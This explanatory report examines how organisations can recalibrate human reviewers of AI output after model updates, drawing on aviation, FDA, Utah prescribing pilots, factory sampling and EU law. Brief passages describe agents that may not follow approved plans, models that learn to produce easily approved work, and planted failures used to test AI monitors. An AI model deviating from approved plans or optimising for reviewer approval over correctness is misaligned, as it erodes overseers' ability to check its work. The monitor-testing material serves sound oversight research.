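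The Boeing 737 MAX had a new flight-control function called MCAS, which automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. According to the final report of the US House of Representatives' transportation committee (2020), Boeing asked the FAA in 2016 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing also extended the function to work at lower speeds. In a 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about MCAS. As a result, neither the evaluators' report nor US airlines' manuals and training materials mentioned it.

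In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement as a familiar kind of tail malfunction and respond quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption reproduced only the tail movement, without the several warnings that a faulty sensor also sets off at once. The test pilots therefore faced an easier problem than the crews did.

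When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training that covered MCAS. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that airline pilots with varying levels of experience now join test pilots in the evaluations, under a law Congress passed in December 2020. This matters because an expert tester may handle a surprise that an ordinary user could not.

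The 737 MAX shows how the system fails when the regulator lacks vital information, but not how well differences training works when the manufacturer discloses everything. Airlines' good safety record is weak evidence that it works well, since better engines, air traffic control and maintenance also contributed.

An AI supplier may fail to report a change without meaning to deceive anyone, because it may not know how its new model's errors differ from the old one's. An organisation can still test reviewers on the new model, as the FAA tests pilots, and find some of the differences itself by comparing both models' answers to the same cases. Keeping up with the pace of updates is harder. An eight-hour course every six weeks would take about 70 hours a year, or 4% of a full-time reviewer's time. That may be manageable, but someone would also have to evaluate the new model, write the course and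 test it on reviewers in time for each update.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI, such as software for finding tumours in scans. A manufacturer normally needs new approval to make a significant change to an approved device. A predetermined change control plan lets it agree on certain changes with the FDA in advance. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). If the manufacturer then follows the steps in the plan, it can release the listed updates without applying again.

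The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan include a description of the planned changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. If a manufacturer wanted to retrain its tumour detector on images from a new brand of scanner, the plan would specify the data, the tests and the results that the new version must achieve. If the new version fell short, the manufacturer couldn't release it under the plan.

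"Retraining" in the guidance usually means retraining the model. The FDA expects manufacturers to explain how they will tell users about an update, and to update users' training if appropriate, but the plans don't automatically require new training for users. A hospital could therefore receive a more accurate tumour detector with new labelling but no new training for its radiologists.

That may be enough for a small update, but testing the detector on stored scans can't show how radiologists will respond to it. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, an AI that was more accurate than most radiologists didn't make them more accurate on average. A manufacturer could meet every target for the device while radiologists relied too little on the new version, or stopped looking for tumours that it still misses. FDA approval of a plan is evidence that the agency found the proposed tests adequate,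 but the benefit to patients also depends on how doctors use the updated device.

Setting the pass mark before seeing the results would also work well for AI models in offices, because it stops a manager who is keen to install a new model from lowering the standard afterwards. Listing the changes in advance is less realistic. A hospital's tumour detector does one defined job, but the supplier of a general-purpose model may change how it reads photographs, follows instructions and writes summaries all at once. The insurer could still write its own plan for the one job it gives the model, with separate pass marks for text and photographs.

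### Doctors' review of an AI that prescribes

Utah has gone further by letting an AI make some medical decisions while doctors gradually check its work less. In October 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne. The AI can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, and may not treat children, pregnant women or people with severe acne.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

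The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives somewhat different terms. Two doctors must independently approve every prescription in the first stage. The company can apply to move to the second stage only after hundreds of cases in which doctors and the AI agreed at least 95% of the time and the AI never missed a condition that should have made it stop. Doctors then review decisions weekly and later audit at least 10% of them each month.

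A severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach sends the pilot back to full review, but the office doesn't list a model update as a trigger. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla requires all parties to sign any amendment to the company's proposal, including its safety protocol. Replacing the model could require an amendment if the proposal names a particular model, but the amendment wouldn't by itself restart the full review.

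An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, has the same gap. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic proposes to update its safety settings regularly and train the AI on clinical outcomes, but its proposal has no rule for restarting the review after an update. The early reviews could therefore justify light checks on an AI that has since become very different.

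Suppose such a pilot issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, doctors check 10% of them, and an update raises the rate of serious errors from 0.1% to 1%. Even if the doctors catch every error in the prescriptions they check, there's a 37% chance that the first month's sample contains no serious errors. About ten prescriptions would have serious errors that month, and about nine of those would go unreviewed. If the update restarted the sequence, doctors would review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before any reached a pharmacy.

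The office has already tightened one of Doctronic's conditions in a way that supports such a restart. Originally, the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one for each of the nearly 200 drugs in the formulary. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. If a good record with blood-pressure drugs isn't enough evidence about antidepressants, the same reasoning applies to using an old model's record to judge a new one.

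The 95% agreement rate is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a doctor can agree with a wrong prescription. If the AI were wrong on 10% of prescriptions and a single doctor noticed half of those errors, the doctor and the AI would still agree 95% of the time. Two doctors who each noticed half of the errors independently would together catch three-quarters. If an objection from either counted as disagreement, the agreement rate would fall to 92.5% and the pilot couldn't advance. The second doctor therefore helps, unless both tend to miss the same errors.

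The result also depends on what the doctors and the AI must agree on. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which clinicians agreed with the company's AI on the main diagnosis 81% of the time and on the treatment plan 99.2% of the time. With a 95% threshold, the system would fail on diagnosis but pass on treatment.

Evidence on patient safety is limited so far. Doctronic sent the office case-by-case comparisons of its AI's outputs with supervising clinicians' decisions, categorised using a published medical risk framework. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the office reports that this submission indicates incidents of no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". But physicians were still overseeing the AI at this stage, so the comparisons don't show how safe the system would be with less review.

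The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April about the Doctronic agreement, and the office acknowledges that the board has raised concerns about supervision of the prescribing pilots. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". But under continuous review, doctors who approve hundreds of correct prescriptions may stop noticing the rare faulty one.

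Utah's approach suits changing models quite well, except that it has no rule for updates. Doctors reduce their checks only as evidence accumulates, and a serious failure restores full review without a long debate. The number of cases required could be a problem if models change quickly. At 100 new patients a week, reaching the 500th patient takes five weeks, so a model replaced after six weeks would have every decision reviewed for most of its time in use. That much review could still be right for prescriptions, but it would be hard to justify for low-risk work.

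### Inspection that responds to bad batches

Factories have long used fixed rules to decide when to inspect more or less. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on how many defective items the sample contains. ISO 2859-1, an international standard for this method, sets the sample sizes and the rules for switching between normal, tightened and reduced inspection.

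Suppose a factory buys valves in lots of 1,000 and sets its acceptance quality limit, roughly the worst average defect rate it will tolerate, at 1%. At the standard's usual inspection level, the inspector tests 80 valves and accepts the lot if no more than two are defective. Under tightened inspection, the inspector still tests 80 but accepts the lot only if no more than one is defective, and under reduced inspection the inspector tests 32.

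| Change in inspection | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two lots rejected within any five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row accepted |
| Normal to reduced | A score of at least 30, steady production and the responsible authority's consent |
| Reduced to normal | One lot rejected, or irregular production |
| Tightened to a halt | Five lots rejected in total during one period of tightened inspection |

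The score measures how comfortably lots have been passing. Under this sampling plan, a lot adds 3 points if its sample has no more than one defective valve and otherwise resets the score to zero, so the supplier needs ten qualifying lots in a row to reach 30.

Here is a possible sequence for a supplier that starts under normal inspection.

| Lot | Inspection | Defective valves in sample | Result | What happens next |
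|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 1 | Accepted | Score rises to 3 |
| 2 | Normal | 3 | Rejected | Score returns to 0 |
| 3 | Normal | 0 | Accepted | Score rises to 3 |
| 4 | Normal | 4 | Rejected | Second rejection in four lots, so inspection tightens |
| 5 | Tightened | 1 | Accepted | One accepted in a row |
| 6 | Tightened | 2 | Rejected | The run starts again |
| 7–11 | Tightened | 0 or 1 each | All accepted | Five in a row, so inspection returns to normal |
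| 12–21 | Normal | 0 or 1 each | All accepted | Score reaches 30, so inspection can be reduced |
| 22 | Reduced | 4 | Rejected | Inspection returns to normal |

The supplier loses the inspector's confidence much faster than it regains it. Two bad lots can tighten inspection and one ends reduced inspection, but qualifying for reduced inspection takes at least ten good lots under this plan. The results determine most of the switches, so nobody has to judge whether the supplier has become less trustworthy.

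In theory, normal inspection accepts about 95% of lots in which 1% of the valves are defective, and only about 1% of lots in which 10% are. The outcome is less certain between those rates. At a 3% defect rate, normal inspection accepts 57% of lots and tightened inspection accepts 30%.

These figures hold only if the inspector recognises every defective valve in the sample. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, testers stopped about 14% of dangerous commands. If an inspector found 14% of defects, a lot with 10% defective valves would pass about 90% of the time instead of 1%. So an organisation that borrowed a switching rule for AI review would also need to measure its reviewers' detection rate.

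The standard is intended for a continuing series of lots, and allows reduced inspection only while production is steady. A model update is more like moving production to another factory, so the old model's results shouldn't count towards reduced inspection of the new model's work. If each lot were a week's output, a model replaced after six weeks would never complete the ten lots needed for reduced inspection. Sampling also measures the average defect rate in a lot, so it could easily miss a new fault that affects only a few photographs.

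### European rules on overreliance and modified systems

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, education and credit scoring as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

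Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest safeguard, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent the bias. The duty to understand a system's abilities could help with the opposite mistake, because an overseer who still distrusts a much-improved model doesn't properly understand what it can do.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify how often they must renew that training. Arguably, an overseer trained on last year's model no longer has the necessary competence, but the Act doesn't set a test for this.

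The EU AI Act requires a new compliance assessment when a system undergoes a "substantial modification." Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count. This exception resembles the FDA's change control plans.

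Under this definition, replacing a model may or may not be a substantial modification. A provider might reasonably argue that a more accurate model with the same purpose still complies. But its remaining errors could fall in cases that overseers have learned to skim, making their oversight less effective. A provider that didn't check for this could wrongly conclude that the system still met Article 14.

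There's no practical experience with these duties yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. If the half-life of developers' use of models stays at six weeks, developers will have switched models several times before either date.

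Even then, these rules won't cover many reviewers. The Act lists as high-risk AI used to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, but software that only summarises claims probably doesn't qualify. If it doesn't, the insurer in the example would have to decide for itself when an update calls for new training.

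## How to recalibrate reviewers when the model changes

An insurer that has to set its own rules for an update can bring its reviewers' trust back into line with the system by telling them what has changed, letting them practise, testing them, or changing what they check. Researchers have tried only some of these measures on systems whose reliability changed. The evidence for the rest comes from systems that stayed the same, so using those measures after an update assumes that the results carry over.

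### Telling reviewers what changed

Notifying reviewers of a change is the easiest measure. Without a notice, a user's understanding can stay based on an earlier version of the system, as *Update Opacity* (2026) describes. Retraining, a redesigned screen or a different checking procedure can also make old habits wrong, so the insurer should announce these as well as new models.

Announcing a new model without details can raise trust more than the model deserves, as it did in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues. A notice with separate error rates for each kind of task is harder to misread. The insurer could tell reviewers that errors have fallen from 11% to 0.3% in text summaries but risen from 4% to 7% in summaries of photographs and scans, and that they should check amounts taken from repair bills.

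Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested statements of this kind with 225 people who spotted fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. A third worked without an AI. Another third had help from an AI and were told that it was 90% accurate overall. The final third had the same help and information, and also saw the AI's accuracy on two types of item that it handled badly, which made up 10 of the 30 items.

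Descriptions of an AI's weak spots could improve people's accuracy in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's mistakes on the kinds of cases it handled poorly, and they relied on it more for everything else. Naming a model's weak spots may therefore make reviewers who are slow to accept an improvement more willing to trust the rest of its work. But the benefit depended on whether people would have spotted the mistakes anyway and whether they knew the right answer. The AI also never changed during the experiment, so Cabrera and colleagues didn't test their suggestion to issue new descriptions with each update.

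To write such a notice, someone has to score the new model on each kind of task. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions short and covering only common or serious failures, because people start to ignore messages that appear all the time.

Reviewers may also read a notice and carry on as before. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) studied 116 people who flew a simulated drone along a road. At each checkpoint, they either let the drone look for potholes or checked the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time until a storm began, and 50% afterwards. People who checked the picture themselves were right at least 80% of the time in both periods. A gauge on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

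People who had only the gauge increased the share of checkpoints they inspected themselves from 15% to 22%, a change that could be due to chance. Another group also saw the warning "This choice might not be a good idea" when they kept relying on the drone during the storm. They increased their share from 17% to 63%. They also became better than the first group at telling damaged road from sound road, although overall accuracy (72% against 60%) didn't differ reliably between the groups.

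The insurer should therefore show the warning about repair bills next to each repair bill summary, as well as in an email on the day of the update. It would also need to know when a warning is justified. Okamura and Yamada knew because they controlled the drone's reliability, but the insurer has to measure how reliable its model is.

### Practice on cases where the versions differ

In the game studied by Solomon and colleagues, people were best at rejecting harmful updates when they saw the old and new versions play the board on which their scores differed most. To test whether this also helped people decide when to rely on the final agent, the experiment had each participant choose, after five updates, whether they or the agent would play a round for a cash bonus. Among people who had seen the boards with the largest differences, but not in the other groups, those who let the agent play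 had better agents than those who didn't. Their agents also scored 9.77 on average, compared with 8.11 for people who had only received notices.

This is some of the most direct evidence for any of the measures, because the system actually changed. But the setting was a simple game, and Solomon and colleagues note that professionals might respond differently. Participants who saw demonstrations of large differences were also worse at judging whether an update had helped on the board they had just corrected. When it had helped, they were right 77.7% of the time, compared with 89.8% for people who saw that same board again. A reviewer who has complained about a particular claim should therefore probably also see the new model's answer to that claim.

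The insurer could build a practice set by running both models on 1,000 saved claims. In the earlier example, the old model makes 100 errors and the new one makes ten, of which at least three are new. If exactly three are new, the new model fixes 93 old errors, so the models differ in correctness on 96 claims. A random 20 of these would contain fewer than one new error on average. The insurer should therefore include all three and fill the other 17 places with errors the new model has fixed.

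A practice set with three new errors in 20 claims makes the new model seem to introduce errors 15% of the time, when the real rate is 0.3%. Telling reviewers the real rates at the start should reduce this distortion, since the practice is meant to teach them where to look. At three minutes a claim, the practice takes each reviewer an hour. Establishing which of the 2,000 saved outputs are right takes more work.

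### Seeded errors

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Real weapons are so rare in baggage that a screener could work for a long time without finding one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener soon learns whether they caught it, and the airport records the share they catch. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners typically catch 80% to 90% of projected threats. Under EU rules, many airports send screeners who fall below a minimum rate for extra training, and they must pass a test before they return to work.

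Fake threats test screeners fairly only if they look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport, where the average catch rate was 88%. After correcting for how they picked the images, the researchers estimated that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners caught all of those images because they looked odd, they would have caught only 82% of the realistic ones.

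The flaws appeared in 65% of images of loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of images of bags. An insurer that made up errors by hand would face a similar risk, because a wrong amount typed into a summary may look unlike anything the model would write. Real mistakes from earlier versions and from tests of the new model would make better planted errors.

The insurer should also vary the errors it plants. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 51% of planted false positives, in which the AI reports something that isn't there, but only 40% of false negatives, in which it misses something that is there. The insurer should also count how many correct summaries reviewers reject. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise seem to catch every error.

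The airport precedent shows that organisations can measure detection routinely and on a large scale. Riz à Porta and colleagues studied how realistic the images were, so their results don't show that projecting them keeps screeners alert. Becker and colleagues' experiment gives more reason to think it does, because adding known targets reduced misses. Neither study involved a system that changed.

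Staff may see seeded errors as a trap. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends seeding known errors but warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers could also learn to look for seeded errors instead of real ones. The insurer can reduce these problems by reporting results for the team as a whole and responding to missed errors with a break or more practice. It must also keep seeded summaries from reaching customers.

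When software checks outputs before people do, reviewers' results alone don't show how many errors get past both. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure the share of deliberately planted flaws that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, has already planted failures in records of AI agents' work to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors. Extending such a test to human reviewers would show whether they catch what the monitors miss.

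### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view first, which also gives the organisation data to analyse later. An insurance reviewer could read the claim file and write down the amount and the cause of damage before opening the AI's summary.

Mitchell and colleagues don't test this, and two sets of experiments in which everyone judged first show that it isn't a complete remedy. In one set, reported in *Adjust for Trust* (2026, first released in February 2025), Srinivasan and Thomason asked doctors to diagnose written cases, then showed them an AI's diagnosis and let them change their minds. When the AI was wrong, doctors who had disagreed with it switched to its answer 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right, doctors with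 low trust kept their own wrong answer 68% of the time, compared with 40% for the others.

After an update, reviewers also have to resolve disagreements differently. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right about 95% of claims, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. With an old model that is 90% reliable, exactly one of them is right on 14% of claims, and the reviewer is right in about two-thirds of those cases. With a 99% reliable model, exactly one is right on about 6% of claims, and the AI is right in 84% of those cases. A rule of judging first could prolong underreliance, because reviewers may feel committed to an answer they have written down. When they disagree with the AI, they should reopen the file rather than assume the AI is wrong.

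Judging first is also slow. If each claim takes ten minutes, judging all 1,000 this way would take 167 hours a week. Judging a random 30 would take five hours and give the insurer an estimate of the AI's reliability that its answers haven't influenced.

### Feedback on outcomes

Reviewers can also learn how their decisions turned out. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports the other experiments in which everyone judged first. 800 people in one experiment and 711 in another predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants first gave probabilities for 12 couples on their own, then saw an AI's predictions and revised their answers. The AI was about 79% accurate. Some participants learned what each couple had decided, some saw explanations of the AI's predictions,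 and others got both or neither.

The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (AI's prediction − first prediction)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its prediction. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, gives the example of someone who starts at 25%, sees the AI predict 50% and moves to 75%. Their weight is 2 because they moved twice as far as the AI's prediction.

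The table shows the effect of feedback in standard deviations, which makes measures with different scales comparable. The figures are the midpoints of the ranges that Ahn and colleagues report.

| | 800 people | 711 people |
|---|---|---|
| Change in weight given to the AI | +0.30 | +0.27 |
| Change in size of prediction errors | −0.16 | −0.05 (could be chance) |

Feedback made people rely on the AI more in both experiments, but clearly improved their predictions in only one. Explanations had no reliable effect on either. With feedback, the share of predictions that overshot the AI's rose from 8.48% to 21.34%, and the share that moved away from the AI's rose from 3.17% to 6.57%.

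Ahn and colleagues regard overshooting as a sign of too much trust. That is only partly convincing, because more extreme predictions can have a lower average error on their measure. If a couple has a 70% chance of a second date, a prediction of 70% has an average error of 42 points, while a prediction of 100% has an average error of 30. In their data, moderate overshooting still improved predictions, and the benefit shrank only when people moved their predictions at least twice as far as the AI's advice.

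A single outcome is a poor guide to a model's reliability. People who did worse because they followed the AI trusted it much less on the next couples, although an AI that is right 79% of the time will be wrong about one time in five. The insurer could avoid this reaction by giving reviewers weekly or monthly totals for each kind of summary instead of telling them about individual mistakes.

The AI in these experiments never changed. In studies where the system did change, the students who classified ships adjusted their estimates after feedback, but Holland and Neyedli's participants didn't adjust their trust.

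Timing is a bigger obstacle for a real insurer. If customers take two months to complain and the model changes every six weeks, every complaint concerns a model the insurer no longer uses. A second reviewer could recheck a sample within days, and the insurer could record which version wrote each summary. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a suitable log for AI companies' research. It covers whether a person reviewed each output, what was wrong with it, how serious the defect was, and whether it was found during review, before release or after release.

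The insurer should then check whether the feedback has changed what reviewers do. Biswas and colleagues point out that a person's stated belief can move in the right direction while their reliance stays the same. If a reviewer knows that text summaries are now 99.7% reliable but still rereads them all, more feedback wouldn't help, and the reviewer may need permission to stop.

### Help that adapts to the reviewer's trust

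Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether an AI could compensate for people trusting it too little or too much by changing how it presents its advice. Besides the doctors, they studied laypeople answering science questions. Each person worked through 30 problems, learned the correct answer after each one and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the AI added reasons to accept its next answer. If the rating was above 8, the AI added reasons why its next answer might be wrong.

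Showing supporting reasons when trust was low reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, and showing opposing reasons when trust was high reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. Both kinds of mistake combined fell by up to 38%, and accuracy rose by up to 20%. Showing reasons all the time worked less well and sometimes made decisions worse. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance.

Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but in one, people answered the science questions with help from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. The figures below cover only problems where the person initially disagreed with the model.

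| | Same help for everyone | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right AI answers rejected, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These effects are large, but only 20 or 30 people took part in each version of the experiment. The simulated AI was right just 64% or 71% of the time, so a trust rating of 9 out of 10 was probably too high. For a model that is 99% reliable, a 9 may be too low. If the insurer kept the same threshold after its update, the system would give trusting reviewers reasons to doubt every summary, even though 99 out of 100 would be correct. The threshold has to depend on the measured reliability of the current version.

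The system also needs an estimate of how much the reviewer trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring this from people's behaviour and the AI's record, and none reliably identified moments of low or high trust. Asking reviewers about their trust after every summary would be tiresome, and a ten-second pause on each of 1,000 weekly summaries would add nearly three hours. The drone experiment offers a simpler approach, which is to base warnings on what people do and on a known fall in reliability. It is also the only one of the two experiments in which the system changed.

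Some people will object to an AI choosing its arguments according to a person's mood. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust, and they say the system must not misrepresent its own beliefs. An insurer with reliable figures for each kind of summary could avoid much of the problem by showing those figures to everyone.

### Fewer approvals, and the loss of practice

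So far, the insurer's reviewers have checked one summary per claim. Suppose the next model can settle a whole claim in 20 steps. In the 33 hours reviewers now spend on 1,000 claims, they would have about six seconds per step if they approved every step, or about a minute per approval if they approved only a plan at the start and the payment at the end. Automated checks could cover the other 18 steps, for example by comparing names and policy numbers with the file.

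This division of labour looks sensible given figures from Claude Code. Users rejected the agent's plans far more often than its commands, and in Anthropic's experiment an automated check stopped many more dangerous commands than people did. But the experiment didn't test the complete arrangement. The agent also may not follow an approved plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that it would. The automated checks should therefore compare each action with the plan.

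The insurer also has to work out which actions it can undo. It can correct a draft letter, but an email telling a customer that the policy covers the damage may commit the insurer to paying. A person should review such an email before it goes out, even though the email itself doesn't pay anything out.

In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues raise a serious objection to having people do less of the work. The more a system does, the less its overseers practise the task and the less able they are to step in when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that weak review could make future models harder to review. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers train models on those approvals, the models will learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

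Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study that provides some evidence for the loss of skill. After clinics introduced an AI that helps doctors find growths that may become cancerous, doctors found such growths less often in procedures done without AI, with the rate falling from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort could explain part of the fall.

Gan and Gan's simulation shows how a sensible organisation could end up in this position. With a weak automated checker, the simulated organisation keeps its people in practice and catches 86.8% of errors. With a strong one, it catches 99.3%, but practice no longer seems worthwhile. If the strong checker then fails, its people catch 21.5% of errors at first, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the weak checker. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and don't come from real reviewers.

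The objection applies to the loss of practice more than to the new division of labour. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend limits on what an agent may do alone, review in batches and automated checks. Approving 20,000 steps at six seconds each would do little to preserve anyone's skill either. They propose that people regularly do the task without AI, and other industries already require something similar. Gan and Gan describe US rules that require nuclear reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days.

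For the insurer, the 30 claims that reviewers judge before seeing the AI's answer could serve this purpose too. Nobody knows whether five hours a week, shared among the team, is enough. Gan and Gan suggest finding out by testing people without the tool and setting the amount of practice by the results. Waiting until skills are needed would be too late. In their example, people lose 10% of their skill each month and retraining takes four months to help, so a team needs to start with 37% more skill than the task requires. (They leave the unit of time open, and a month is only an illustration.)

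### A full procedure for the insurer

The insurer can combine most of these measures. No study has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for its parts varies.

| Step | Evidence from systems that changed | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Notice for each kind of summary | A warning at the right moment worked better than a constant display (Okamura and Yamada) | Descriptions of a stable AI's weak spots (Cabrera and colleagues) |
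| Practice where versions differ | Better choices between versions in a game (Solomon and colleagues) | – |
| Full review of the first 300 outputs | None | Probability theory |
| Seeded errors | None | Airport screening (Riz à Porta and colleagues) |
| Judging first on a sample | None | A proposal (Mitchell and colleagues) |
| Outcome totals | Mixed results from laboratory tasks | More reliance on a stable AI, with little gain in accuracy (Ahn and colleagues) |
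| Review rates with triggers | None | Rules from factories and medical pilots |

Before the switch, the insurer runs both versions on 1,000 saved claims and sets separate pass marks for text and pictures. If the new version passes, the insurer writes the notice, and each reviewer spends an hour on the practice set.

Reviewers then read the first 300 real outputs in full and record the results for each kind of summary. If claims arrive in the usual proportions, 270 of these are text summaries and 30 involve a photograph or scan. Finding no errors in all 300 would put the overall error rate below 1%, provided reviewers missed none, but 30 picture summaries are far too few to show the same for pictures. Suppose reviewers find one error in the text summaries and two in the picture summaries. Two errors in 30 are compatible with any rate from about 1% to 22%, so reviewers should keep reading every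 picture summary.

The insurer mixes 50 seeded errors into the same batch. If reviewers catch 30, the estimated detection rate is 60%, and the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.14, or 14 percentage points

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 46% to 74%, a margin of 14 points either way. Halving that margin would take 200 seeds. With 25 seeds in each kind of summary, the margin for each kind is about 19 points. If five reviewers see ten seeds each, the margin for one reviewer is 30 points, so the test measures the team and can't fairly rank its members.

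Even 60% may be too optimistic, because people miss fewer errors when errors are common. With 50 seeds and about three real errors among 350 summaries, 15% of what reviewers read is wrong. The insurer should therefore keep adding about five seeds a week after the first batch, because reviewers will have few real errors to keep them alert.

Because the reviewers found an error in the text summaries, they keep reading every summary until they reach 470. If they find no second error, the rate of errors they can catch is probably below 1%. If they catch 60% of errors, the real error rate is then below about 1.7%.

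The insurer can now set a review rate for each kind of summary. As before, reading a summary is worthwhile if it saves more than the two minutes it takes. Suppose a missed error usually takes eight hours to repair, but takes 40 hours for the 100 of the 900 weekly text summaries that support large payments.

| Kind of summary | Per week | Errors found | Repair time saved per summary read | Share to read |
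|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, ordinary payment | 800 | 1 in 470 | 1 minute | 10% |
| Text, large payment | 100 | 1 in 470 (all text) | 5 minutes | All |
| Photograph or scan | 100 | 2 in 30 | 32 minutes | All |

Reading all the ordinary text summaries takes more time than it saves, but a 10% sample will reveal a large decline. Reviewers now read 280 real summaries a week, which takes just over nine hours instead of 33. If the error rates match the earlier example and detection stays at 60%, about 5.4 errors a week reach customers, compared with four if reviewers read everything. The extra errors take about 12 hours to repair, while reading fewer summaries saves 24.

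The insurer should decide in advance what will end the lighter review.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model, or someone changes its instructions or the documents it receives | Start again with the first 300 outputs |
| Reviewers find two or more errors in a week's 80 ordinary text summaries | Read all text summaries until a new run of 470 contains no more than one error |
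| A serious error reaches a customer | Read every summary of that kind while someone finds the cause |
| Reviewers catch seven or fewer of the last 20 seeded errors | Retrain and retest the reviewers, with a second reader for large payments and pictures |
| More than half of the summaries that reviewers reject turn out to be correct | Repeat the practice on errors that the new version has fixed |

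If the supplier silently switched to a model with a 10% error rate in text summaries, the weekly sample would trigger a full review within a week 96% of the time. False alarms would occur in about 1% of weeks. But if the error rate rose only to 2%, the sample would trigger a review in just a quarter of weeks, and the model might be replaced before anyone noticed the decline.

When reviewers miss seeded errors, a different response is needed, because reading more summaries does little good if they overlook the errors in them. A team with a true detection rate of 60% would fail any one check of 20 seeded errors about 2% of the time, but would fail 77% of the time if its detection rate had fallen to 30%. At five seeded errors a week, a check takes four weeks, which leaves two weeks to act on the result if the model stays in use for six.

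When reviewers wrongly reject a summary, their trust may be lagging behind an improvement in the model. To count these cases, a second person has to recheck what reviewers reject, preferably without knowing who rejected it. Without this recheck, the insurer would see only the errors that reached customers, and might respond to each one by making its reviewers more suspicious.

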